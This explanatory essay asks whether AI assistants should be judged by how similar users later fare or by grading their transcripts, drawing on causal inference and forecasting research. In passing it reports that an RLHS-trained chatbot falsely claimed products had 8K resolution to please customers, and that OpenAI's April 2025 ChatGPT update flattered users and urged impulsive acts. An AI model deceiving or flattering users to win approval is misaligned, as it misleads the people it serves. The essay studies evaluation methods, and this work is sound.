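# Judging Whether AI Help Helps: Outcomes of Similar Users or Judgments of Individual Transcripts

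## Two ways to tell whether AI help helped

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions and gives advice in conversation. The companies that build assistants, and the researchers and regulators who oversee them, want to know whether the advice helps people. They mostly judge this by reading conversations, or having another model read them, and grading what the assistant wrote. Medical researchers often judge a treatment by following people who received it and comparing them with similar people who did not. Overseers could evaluate AI help the same way.

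Suppose a 41-year-old woman who starts a new job in three weeks is sleeping about five hours a night. She asks an AI assistant what to do. It asks about her evenings, and she writes that she lies awake rehearsing her first day. It suggests getting up at a fixed time, keeping her phone out of bed, and spending half an hour earlier in the evening writing down her worries. It also says she should see a doctor if the problem continues. She thanks it and closes the chat.

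A grader would read that conversation and check whether the advice agrees with sleep medicine, whether the assistant missed a sign of depression or a breathing disorder, and whether the tone was right. The grader may be the woman herself, a sleep doctor, a paid rater or a grading model. The grader's verdict is a transcript judgment. To reach it, the grader can use all the case details, meaning everything specific to this user and this conversation.

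An outcome analyst might never read the conversation. The analyst would look for people who resembled the user before any advice came, on recorded traits such as age, sleep and occupation. Some of them got this kind of advice and some did not. The analyst would then compare how long each group sleeps two months later and how many in each group are still in the new job after a year. Sleep and employment are downstream outcomes here, meaning that they happen to users after the conversation and are measured separately from it.

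### What benefit means

Both methods are after the same quantity. The benefit of the advice is the difference between the woman's outcome with it and the outcome she would have had without it. Statisticians call these two values potential outcomes:

benefit = Y(with help) − Y(without help)

If she would sleep 6.5 hours with the advice and 6.2 without it, the benefit is 0.3 hours. Her sleep has increased by 1.5 hours since she asked, but most of that increase would have happened without the advice as she got used to her new job.

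Nobody can observe how much advice helped one person, because we can see her outcome with the advice or without it, but not both. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In his example, a schoolchild spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. A test at the end can measure how the child did with it, but not how the same child would have done with the standard programme.

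Holland described two ways around the problem. In the "scientific" approach, we assume that things stay the same unless something disturbs them. For example, a person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes the room would otherwise have stayed dark. In the "statistical" approach, we estimate an average effect instead of an individual one, using some people to learn about Y(with help) and others to learn about Y(without help). Both approaches depend on assumptions that the data cannot test. A grader who calls the sleep advice helpful does something close to the first, filling in the missing value from general knowledge of how sleep works and how people take advice. The outcome analyst does the second, but narrows the population to people like the user.

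In its simplest form the narrowed estimate is

estimated benefit = mean outcome of the k most similar helped people − mean outcome of the k most similar unhelped people

where k is a number that the analyst picks. The statistics paper *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) treats this as the standard method against which to test more elaborate ones. With k = 50, say, the analyst finds the 50 people most like the woman who got sleep advice and the 50 most like her who got none. If the first group now averages 6.6 hours and the second 6.3, the estimate is 0.3 hours. The subtraction is trivial and the assumption behind it is not. Among people with the same recorded traits, who got the help must have nothing to do with how well they would have slept either way, and people who go looking for advice may well differ from people who don't.

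Two sleep studies show how much depends on the second term. In *Assessing the Feasibility, Usability, Acceptability, and Efficacy of an AI Chatbot*, Liu and Liu (2026) had adults with poor sleep spend two weeks texting a chatbot built on a Google language model. Of the 107 who enrolled, 42 were included in the final analysis. They rated their satisfaction with the chatbot 27.3 out of 32 and reported sleeping 1.4 hours longer than before. But the study had no comparison group, so the 1.4 hours is the difference between sleep before and after using the chatbot, not between sleep with and without it. Liu and Liu say they cannot establish causality. People tend to join sleep studies during a bad spell, which often passes on its own.

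*Digital App Based Cognitive Behaviour Therapy CBT‐I Course Improving Insomnia* reports a trial that randomly assigned people to a control group or to an app-based course of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, an established treatment. In the course group, 48.2% reached remission, meaning a score below 8 on a 28-point insomnia questionnaire, compared with 18% of the control group. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the gap of about 30 percentage points is a fair estimate of the average benefit. If the course kept nobody from recovering, about 18 of every 48 people who recovered on it would have recovered anyway, but no one can tell which people those were.

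### How overseers judge assistants today

The easiest judgment to collect is the user's own, given by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but few users click either. In *Mind the Goal*, Piskala, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that answers employees' questions about topics such as leave and expenses. They found negative feedback in 0.9% of single-exchange sessions and 2.65% of longer ones.

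Developers and researchers therefore also recruit people to score conversations. Some raters score more generously than others, so *SimulatorArena* (2025), a study of whether simulated users can replace real ones in such tests, rescaled the human ratings to reduce that bias. When a subject needs expertise, specialists score against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to write sleep guidance from Fitbit records in a research database. Medical students rated the smallest model's guidance 4.99 out of 5 for safety, 4.74 for readability and 4.06 for overall quality. These are good scores for the text, but they don't measure how anyone slept after reading it.

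Human readers are slow, so grading models now do much of the work, often with quite short instructions. One prompt in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) tells a model to estimate the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5, "Based ONLY on this transcript", considering among other things whether the replies were relevant, whether the user was likely to reach their goal and whether the tone was polite. A prompt in *Towards a Personal Health Large Language Model* (2024) tells the grading model to act as a sleep expert and check recommendations for claims that are false or that expert consensus rejects. Piskala and colleagues have three models vote on whether the assistant met each of the user's goals, and human experts decide when all three disagree. One bad reply along the way fails the whole goal, and by this strict standard the assistant met 78% of goals. They concede that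 the method may miss fluent but false statements, which are hard to catch without checking something outside the conversation.

Grading models make it possible to judge very large numbers of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used models to grade 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025 for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Over 95% of the main grading model's grades fell within one level of the human grade, which is a fairly loose match on a scale with only four levels, from none to severe. A more important limit is that they mainly measured the *potential* for harm, because privacy rules confined them to single transcripts, which rarely show what the user went on to do. They also searched for traces of actual harm, such as a user who came back to express regret. They regard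 the resulting counts as a probable lower bound, because people who regret following advice may never return to mention it.

Developers also train assistants on judgments like these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative replies to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant to write more replies that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues note that newer training also uses other material, including text generated from written specifications of good behaviour, but that human feedback remains central. They add that most preference data capture only what people want in the short term.

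Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluations at Work* that standard evaluations measure a model's potential under idealised conditions, and that on release day a developer can report test scores and user trials but no realised gains in productivity. Any such gains would come after release.

### Satisfaction and outcomes

When the woman with the new job clicks thumbs-up, she has read the advice but hasn't had time to think it over. Her click is her own judgment of the transcript. It may include a prediction of how things will go, which the assistant has just influenced.

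In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured customers' satisfaction separately from their outcomes. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products, chooses one or none, and rates the service. The outcome score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product fails the customer's stated requirement. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price that would have met the requirement divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scores 1. The researchers trained a small open model on the immediate ratings. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the outcome score fell below zero. In one example, the customer needs a screen with 8K resolution, and the trained chatbot claims that two of the products have it when none does. A language model played the customers in these training runs, so the result shows that satisfaction and outcomes can move in opposite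 directions, but not how often they do so among real users with current assistants.

Satisfaction is not an outcome, even when it is measured across many users. The two are easy to confuse because studies of satisfaction, like studies of outcomes, can have large samples and comparison groups. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found no statistically significant difference in satisfaction among users of the top three consumer assistants. The three may be equally useful. Or satisfaction may depend heavily on interface, style and price, as the paper suggests, which would make it a poor measure of usefulness.

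OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a clearer example. It describes a ChatGPT update that the company launched in April 2025 and began to withdraw within days. Before launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users, and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Users seemed to like the update, but it also flattered them, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI had the comparison that Liu and Liu lacked, but it measured users' reactions to the product rather than how they fared. Reading the model's responses worked somewhat better in this case. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive test results.

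Graders and users do not reliably agree either. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) studied AI-written overviews in search engines and found that automatic quality scores correlated only weakly with users' reported satisfaction. So a grader's mark can differ from the user's satisfaction, and both can differ from what happens later.

The word "outcome" can also mislead. *SimulatorArena* uses "outcome quality" to mean how well the assistant completed the task, such as how good the finished document is, as opposed to how the conversation felt. That distinction is useful, but both describe the session itself, and a rater can admire a job application that never gets an interview. Later sections examine the case for using outcomes after the session, such as whether the user got the interview, how they sleep, or how their job is going a year later. In that case, satisfaction is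 only a possible proxy, measured early in place of the outcome that matters, and whether it is a good proxy has to be tested.

### What the verdict is for

How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to do. Someone looking into a complaint wants to know whether one reply to one person was good, and the transcript is direct evidence of that. The similar-user estimate indicates whether this kind of advice tends to help this kind of person, so it would not reflect a mistake made only in that person's conversation.

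A company deciding whether to release a new model, or whether its assistant should recommend a doctor sooner, by contrast, wants to know the average effect across users, which Holland's statistical solution provides. The company can randomly assign users to the old or new version and compare their sleep two months later, without judging any single conversation.

Training is the most demanding use of a verdict. It requires scores for a great many replies, preferably soon, but data on how a user sleeps two months later is slow to collect, and the user may have had dozens of other conversations by then. The model also changes in response to the scores, so an error that would do little damage in a one-off assessment can grow. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data when training the update it withdrew, and it believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

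There are three positions on how overseers should judge AI help. The outcome position is that they should compare what later happened to similar users with and without the help, and give little weight to how the conversation reads. The transcript position is that they should judge the conversation itself, because records of similar people seldom include the details that determine whether advice was right for a particular person. The combined position is that they should use outcomes to choose which transcripts to read and to check whether the readers' verdicts predict those outcomes.

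## The case for relying on the outcomes of similar users

Suppose sleep doctors read a thousand conversations like the one about the new job and approve most of them. Two months later, the people who got the advice sleep no better than similar people who got none. On the outcome position, the overseer should trust the sleep figures over the doctors. The argument goes:

1. People who predict from case details give those details more weight than they deserve.
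2. The record of similar cases usually predicts better than these people do.
3. Someone who judges a transcript is predicting from case details.
4. So when a transcript judgment conflicts with the record of similar users, it should yield to the record.

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people weigh the details of a case and how well past records predict outcomes. Their subjects were mostly students, clinicians and planners. Their findings apply here to the extent that people who grade AI conversations are in the same situation.

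### Base-rate neglect

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as similar to the current one. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, tested whether people use base rates when they also have a description of the individual. They gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of a student called Tom W. It described him as orderly, with a rather dull writing style, a taste for science fiction and little sympathy for other people. The participants ranked nine fields by how likely Tom was to be studying each. Another 65 people ranked the fields by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each, and a third group of 69 estimated the share of all graduate students in each field.

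The likelihood rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with the resemblance rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares of students in each field. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although people estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The psychology students thought this despite having little trust in the sketch. They guessed that the kind of personality test behind it would predict the right field only 23% of the time.

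In another experiment, 171 people read five short descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from a file of 100 engineers and lawyers. Kahneman and Tversky told 85 of them that the file held 30 engineers, and told the other 86 that it held 70. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect that this difference should have:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

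The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the description would be if the man were an engineer than if he were a lawyer. Everyone read the same descriptions, so the ratio cancels out when we compare the groups. People who heard "70 engineers" should therefore give odds about 5.4 times as high as people who heard "30 engineers", since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) ≈ 5.4. If the "30" group gives a description 50%, the "70" group should give it about 84%. The actual averages were 50% for the "30" group and 55% for the "70" group.

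People used the base rate correctly when they had nothing else to go on. Asked about a man with no description, they answered 30% or 70%, depending on their group. But they stopped using it when they read about a capable and popular man named Dick, even though his description contained nothing that bore on his occupation. The median answer for him was 50% in both groups.

The experiment most like transcript grading comes from a master's thesis by Beyth, which Kahneman and Tversky also report. Statistics students read seven paragraphs, each describing how a trainee teacher had performed in one practice lesson. Some of them rated the lesson, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. The predictions were just as extreme as the ratings. It can be fair to call a lesson excellent, but a forecast should stay closer to the average because a lot happens to a teacher in five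 years.

Some grading, such as checking replies for false claims, rates the advice and predicts nothing. But an overseer who concludes from good grades that users are better off is doing what Beyth's students did, using a rating of the session as a forecast of what came after it. Kahneman and Tversky also argue that people feel more confident in a prediction when the evidence behind it is consistent, whether or not consistency makes it more accurate. AI assistants write fluent and coherent replies, so graders may well be overconfident in their verdicts.

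Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that psychologists had oversold these findings. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned the rates from experience, can think of them as frequencies, and have base rates that are reliable and more informative than the case details. Koehler also objected to treating Bayes' rule as the automatic standard, because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous or unstable. Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, had already rerun the engineer–lawyer problem and found that people came closer to Bayes' rule when they watched the random drawing themselves. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a commentary on Koehler's article, accepts much of the critique but suggests that Koehler may have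 overstated it, and defends both laboratory experiments and the Bayesian standard.

Given Koehler's work, the claim should be that people underuse base rates rather than ignore them. This weaker claim is still enough to support relying on the outcomes of similar users. Graders of AI conversations also work under conditions that, by Koehler's own account, are poor for using base rates. They read one chat at a time, rarely learn what happened to the user, and have no table of frequencies to consult.

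More recent experiments still find the bias. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), subjects estimated how likely it was that a project was a success after seeing an imperfect signal about it. By Bayes' rule, the signal should change their estimates most when about half of all projects succeed, but their estimates moved by about the same number of percentage points whatever the success rate.

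Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, tested whether feedback corrects the problem. Their task had the structure of a medical test: 15% of people have the disease, and the test is right 80% of the time, so someone who tests positive has a 41% chance of being ill. More than half of the subjects first gave answers that ignored the 15%. They then played 200 rounds, seeing the true state after each one. The average answer fell only from 64% to 54%. A comparison group that received only the feedback, and never learned the two percentages, ended at 46%. People who thought they already understood the problem learned less from the results.

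Two changes nearly removed the error. When Esponda and colleagues told subjects after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average answer ended at 43%. When they summarised past results in a simple table, it ended at 44%. So graders may need someone to count the results and show them the totals, as well as letting them see how individual users fared.

### What a grader's approval is worth

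Suppose an assistant's sleep advice benefits 20% of the users who get it. A grader approves 90% of the chats that helped and 60% of those that did not. These numbers are invented, but it would not be surprising for a grader to approve many chats that made no difference, since advice can be sensible and go unused. Among 1,000 chats:

| | Helped | Did not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 180 | 480 | 660 |
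| Not approved | 20 | 320 | 340 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The probability that an approved chat helped is

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 27%

The grader approves 90% of helpful chats but also 60% of unhelpful ones, so nearly three-quarters of the approved chats did nothing for the user. Approval has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 (0.9/0.6), which raises the probability that a chat helped from 20% to 27%. Disapproval is more informative here, because only 20 of the 340 rejected chats helped, about 6%. If the grader approved just 10% of the unhelpful chats, the probability that an approved chat helped would rise to 69%. The calculation is the same whether the grader is a sleep doctor or a model. Both need to get the 20% base rate from another source, because it isn't in the transcript.

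Where the grade and the outcome are both matters of degree, the corresponding rule is regression towards the mean:

prediction = base rate + r × (case signal − its mean)

The base rate here is the average outcome in the reference class, the case signal is the grade, and r is the correlation between grades and outcomes. The rule uses standard deviations for distances from each average. Suppose people like the woman with the new job average 6.3 hours of sleep two months later, with a standard deviation of one hour, and her chat gets a grade two standard deviations above average. If r is 0.3, we should predict that her sleep will be 0.6 standard deviations above average, or 6.9 hours. A forecaster who made the prediction as extreme as the grade, as Beyth's students did, would predict 8.3 hours. If r is zero, the grade doesn't help, and we should predict 6.3 hours for everybody.

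Knowing that their predictions correlate only weakly with outcomes does not seem to make people more cautious. Kahneman and Tversky studied experienced Israeli army officers who assessed candidates over several days and then predicted their final grades in officer school. The officers knew from research that their predictions correlated only about 0.2 to 0.4 with the results. Yet in over 200 cases, their predicted grades were spread out almost exactly like the real ones, except that they predicted too few failures.

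Under both rules, the overseer still uses the transcript judgment but weights it by its accuracy, and that weight may be small. "Yield" in the argument's conclusion therefore has to mean that the overseer moves the verdict towards the record of similar users' outcomes, and moves it all the way only if transcript judgments carry no information about outcomes. Measuring how much information they carry requires outcome data.

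### The outside view

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo (1993) distinguished two ways to forecast. People who take the inside view predict a case from its own details and a story of how it will unfold, while those who take the outside view predict from the record of similar cases instead.

Their best-known example comes from Kahneman's own experience. In the 1970s, he belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a school curriculum on decision-making. The members each estimated how long the remaining work would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The expert also thought this team was slightly below average, but had given an estimate as short as everyone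 else's a few minutes earlier. The team finished eight years later.

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) studied the same error under controlled conditions in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take, even when one knows that similar tasks have overrun. They asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted an average of only 49 days. In a later experiment, students who only recalled past assignments were still too optimistic. The optimism went away only when students had to connect that experience to the current task.

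Buehler and colleagues also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's, which limits how far this evidence applies to graders. A grader who reads a stranger's chat is judging someone else's plans and has less reason to be hopeful. The planning fallacy applies more directly to users who click thumbs-up because they expect to follow the advice. A user who plans to get up at seven every morning, for example, is predicting their own behavior, as the participants in the research did.

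Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, set it out in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster:

1. picks a reference class of past projects;
2. works out how their results were distributed;
3. places the new project in that distribution.

Past cost overruns show why planners might need to look at the outcomes of similar projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the forecast in about nine out of ten projects. The average overrun was 28% across all projects and 45% for rail.

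An early use of reference class forecasting was for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had a base estimate of £255 million. Based on the record of similar projects, they needed to add 57%, for a total of about £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Edinburgh later built a different and shorter route at a much higher cost, so the final cost was not a fair test of the forecast. Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) provide better evidence in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. Using data from real projects, they compared the method with two standard techniques, one that simulates the project's possible course and one that extrapolates from its progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time.

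That supports the claim that records are a better guide than stories, at least where past projects are plentiful and someone recorded how they ended. It is less clear whether the planners' mistakes were honest. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that some planners deliberately quote low figures to win approval. The outside view corrects for this too, since it doesn't depend on what a project's promoters say. Companies that grade their own assistants also have an interest in the result, so overseers may value outcome records partly because they are harder to exaggerate.

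### Clinicians against formulas

The longest-running comparison of judgment with records comes from clinical psychology. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical rules predicted the same things, such as success in training or whether a parolee would reoffend. The rules did at least as well as the clinicians in all but perhaps one study.

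William Grove, David Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the exercise with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. "Mechanical" prediction means combining the information by a fixed procedure, such as a formula or a table. It was about 10% more accurate on average. The studies divided as follows, with ranges because the shares depended on the method of analysis:

| Result | Share of studies |
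|---|---|
| Mechanical prediction substantially better | 33–47% |
| Clinical prediction substantially better | 6–16% |
| About equal | the rest |

More experienced clinicians did no better relative to the rules than less experienced ones, and clinicians did worse relative to the rules when they had interviews to draw on. The interview finding is the most relevant to judging transcripts, because an interview is a conversation with the person whose future is being predicted. Therapists also seldom foresee which of their patients will get worse.

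But Meehl asked how to combine the information about a case, in the head or by a rule, and these studies do not test case details against the record of similar cases. A statistical rule uses details too. It might take a patient's age, test scores and interview answers, and weight each by how well it predicted past outcomes. An outcome analyst who wanted to follow Meehl would have good reason to use the transcript, for example by recording whether users mentioned snoring and checking how those who did fared. So the clinical studies support having a rule weigh the evidence instead of the reader, but they don't support leaving the conversation unread. In about half the studies, the two methods did roughly equally well. A reader who does as well as the formula needs no outcome database, although the formula may be cheaper once it exists.

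### Asking one other person

The outside view does not always need a large database. Gilbert et al. (2009) tested it with a reference class of one in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*.

In their first experiment, women students predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others learned only how much one other woman had enjoyed meeting him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, each woman then received the other kind of information too, so that all of them knew the same things before the date. The women who had relied on another woman's report made errors half as large as those of the women who had relied on the profile and photograph. Yet 75% of the women believed the profile and photograph would have served them better for that date, and 84% believed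 this about a future date. The experiment produced 25 forecasts. National Geographic counts 33 women and eight men, presumably because the first woman to meet each man supplied the report rather than a forecast.

The second experiment had 88 participants. Each wrote a story and expected a peer to use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how being assigned each one would make them feel. The other half learned only how one other student had felt after being assigned the least flattering type. Everyone was then assigned that type. Prediction errors were 63% smaller among those who had only the other student's reaction. A separate group of 63 students thought the descriptions would be more useful.

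Gilbert's explanation, in the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?*, is that people wrongly believe they are all very different from one another. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025), people asked how happy a blind person is imagine themselves in that person's place, and they imagine *becoming* blind rather than having been blind for years. Relying on the other person's own report avoids both mistakes, and the report also reflects the effects of things nobody thought to describe. In an experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson, people predicted how they would feel after receiving a prize and then doing a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was forgot to allow for the tedium, while those who knew only how an earlier participant had felt predicted accurately, because that person's answer already reflected it. Similarly, figures on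 how users sleep already reflect how many of them forgot the advice by the weekend.

With 25 forecasts, the true reduction in error could be much smaller or larger than half. *Extreme updating*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that a photograph and a short profile contain very little information compared with meeting someone. One contributor also cites research suggesting that women's judgments of a man move towards other women's. This second objection is serious because every woman had seen the earlier report before her date. If the report influenced how much she enjoyed herself, it would look like a better predictor than it was, even though all the women were told the same things.

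Later work by the same researchers broadly supports the earlier results but draws more modest conclusions. In a project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, they write that they replicated the results in a Korean sample and found reports from strangers as useful as reports from friends. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) concludes that a stranger's reaction is *sometimes* a better guide than a description.

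In a passage that Bownds (2009) reproduces in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues say that relying on another person should work better than imagination when people differ little and imagination is badly wrong, and worse when people differ a lot and imagination is only slightly wrong. They add that nobody knows which situation is more common in everyday life. Lambert, in *Pleasure by Proxy*, reports Gilbert's example of a case where the method would fail, which is asking a stranger's favourite number to predict your own.

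We can put this condition more exactly. Suppose outcomes among similar people vary around their average with variance σ². If we predict one person's outcome from a single other person's, the expected squared error is 2σ², because both of them vary. If we use the average of k similar people, it is

σ² × (1 + 1/k)

If the standard deviation (σ) among similar users is one hour of sleep, the typical error in predicting a user's outcome is about 1.4 hours using one neighbour and 1.0 hours using fifty. Adding more neighbours can't bring the error below σ, but matching users more closely can reduce σ. A reader who notices something decisive in the conversation may also beat that limit. Recommender systems rely on close matches in collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from people with similar past tastes. For AI help, choosing the traits to match on is difficult because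 every user belongs to many reference classes with different outcomes.

### When people have both kinds of information

An overseer will usually have both a transcript and some record of outcomes, and may hope to weigh the two sensibly. *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings* (Walsh and Ayton, 2009) tested whether people can do this. Students and a few university staff imagined being diagnosed with kidney disease and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read a description of the disease and of dialysis. Another group learned only that ten people who had lived with an unnamed condition for at least a year rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, which was the real figure for a sample of kidney patients. A third group received both.

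Of the 591 people in the analysis, those who saw only the patients' average gave the most optimistic predictions and came closest to 6.5. Those who saw only the description were the most pessimistic, and those who saw both fell in between. So people used the patients' reports, but used them less when they also had a description to imagine. Even people who saw only the average predicted that they would be less happy than the patients were. Their own current happiness averaged 6.8, and Walsh and Ayton suggest that they found it hard to believe that kidney patients were nearly as happy as they were.

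The remaining experiments ruled out several good reasons people might have had for discounting the average. Walsh and Ayton invented a disease, "piciloma", so that nobody could have prior beliefs about it, and gave people an average of 3, 5 or 7. The average again had less influence when a description came with it. People relied on the average just as much when it came from 10 patients as when it came from 1,000, which suggests they weren't discounting it because ten patients were too few.

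Nobody in these studies developed the disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' average as the correct answer. People who saw the average were therefore almost certain to score as more accurate. This makes the experiments weak evidence that other people's results predict well, but much stronger evidence that people discount such results when they also have a vivid description. If graders do the same, showing them outcome figures alongside the transcript will help less than it should, and the overseer would do better to combine the two by a rule.

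### From predicting outcomes to estimating benefit

Almost all the evidence above concerns how accurate forecasts were, such as forecasts of when a thesis would be finished, what a rail project would cost or how much someone would enjoy a speed date. To estimate the benefit of help, we also have to estimate what would have happened without it and subtract that. The 48.2% recovery rate in the insomnia trial is a good base rate for predicting whether the next person on the course will recover, but it overestimates the benefit of the course by 18 percentage points.

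The record's advantage in prediction may even come from factors that cancel out when estimating the effect of advice. How long someone sleeps two months from now probably depends mainly on age, health, work and past sleep, and only a little on one conversation. A database of similar people captures those main factors well, so it can easily beat a sleep doctor at predicting hours of sleep. But they affect sleep with or without the advice, so they largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference is the effect of the advice, and the doctor may know a good deal about that from trials of similar treatments.

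Estimating a difference also takes far more data. With a standard deviation of one hour, the average of 50 people has a standard error of 0.14 hours, which is good enough for forecasting sleep. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.2 hours, so an estimated benefit of 0.3 hours would be compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of 0.7 hours. To reduce the standard error to 0.05 hours, the analyst would need 800 similar people in each group. Even a sample that large would not correct for unrecorded differences between people who seek advice and people who don't.

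## The case for judging the transcript itself

An estimate such as 0.3 hours of extra sleep describes a group of users. People who favour transcript judgment think an overseer also has to answer for what the assistant wrote to each user. They judge a reply by the information available to the assistant when it wrote it, much as courts judge doctors by whether the treatment met the standard of care rather than whether the patient recovered. Someone can hold this view and still accept that records of similar people predict outcomes well.

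### Decisive details

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 review favoured statistical rules over clinicians, also made the best-known argument against following such rules blindly. He imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg, we sensibly drop the formula. In a 1996 article, Meehl and William Grove explained that the formula leaves out broken legs because the imaginary sociologist who built it had studied 750 cases, none of which involved a broken leg. We don't need such cases, because we already know how a broken leg affects mobility.

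Conversations with an assistant contain facts like this. Suppose the woman with the new job mentions that two weeks ago she began taking steroid tablets in the evening. Steroids can cause insomnia, and doctors often advise taking them in the morning. An analyst who matches users on age, sleep and occupation would not know about the tablets and would give her the same estimate as the users she was matched with. A sleep doctor reading the chat would see that the advice about phones and worries had missed a likely cause.

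But people make too many broken-leg exceptions. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who may depart from a statistical rule make more wrong exceptions than right ones. In one study they describe, a statistical rule for diagnosing progressive brain disease from test scores classified 83% of new cases correctly, while two groups of clinicians managed 63% and 58%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's answers, they improved to between 68% and 75%, which was still worse than copying the rule. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), a study of 15 firms that tested job applicants, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li similarly found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner.

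A made-up example shows how even a good reader can do harm by overriding the estimate. Among 1,000 chats, 20 contain a fact that should overturn the estimate. The reader spots 18 of them, but also wrongly sees such a fact in 5% of the other 980, which is 49 chats, so only 18 of her 67 overrides are right. Her overrides are still worthwhile overall if missing a real one of these facts does more than 2.7 times as much harm as a needless override (49/18). That could easily be true when the missed fact is a sign of suicide risk, but it probably isn't when the question is whether a bedtime tip was useful.

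Overrides help in some conditions. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a computer's figure. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. People may well make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones when they feel that the figure looks wrong. If graders are similar, an overseer should let them overrule the record when they can name a specific fact and say how it would change the result, but not when they have only a general impression of the chat.

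### Good advice that ends badly

Advice can be right and still turn out badly. If the assistant tells a user to see a doctor about chest pain and the user has a car accident on the way, the advice was still good. An overseer who judged the advice by the accident would be making the mistake that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey (1988) called outcome bias.

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, by Baron and Hershey, reports five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a heart condition had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the decision on a seven-point scale from −3, incorrect and inexcusable, to +3, clearly correct. They gave higher ratings when the man lived than when he died, although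 they knew the risk was 8% in both versions and the doctor had no other information. In other cases, about gambles for money, students judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option would have paid badly. Yet most of the students Baron and Hershey asked agreed that outcomes should not affect such ratings.

Professionals do the same thing when they read records. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of real cases in which a patient was harmed. They wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points. An overseer who has experts review complaints about an assistant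 should therefore hide the outcome from them until they have given their verdicts.

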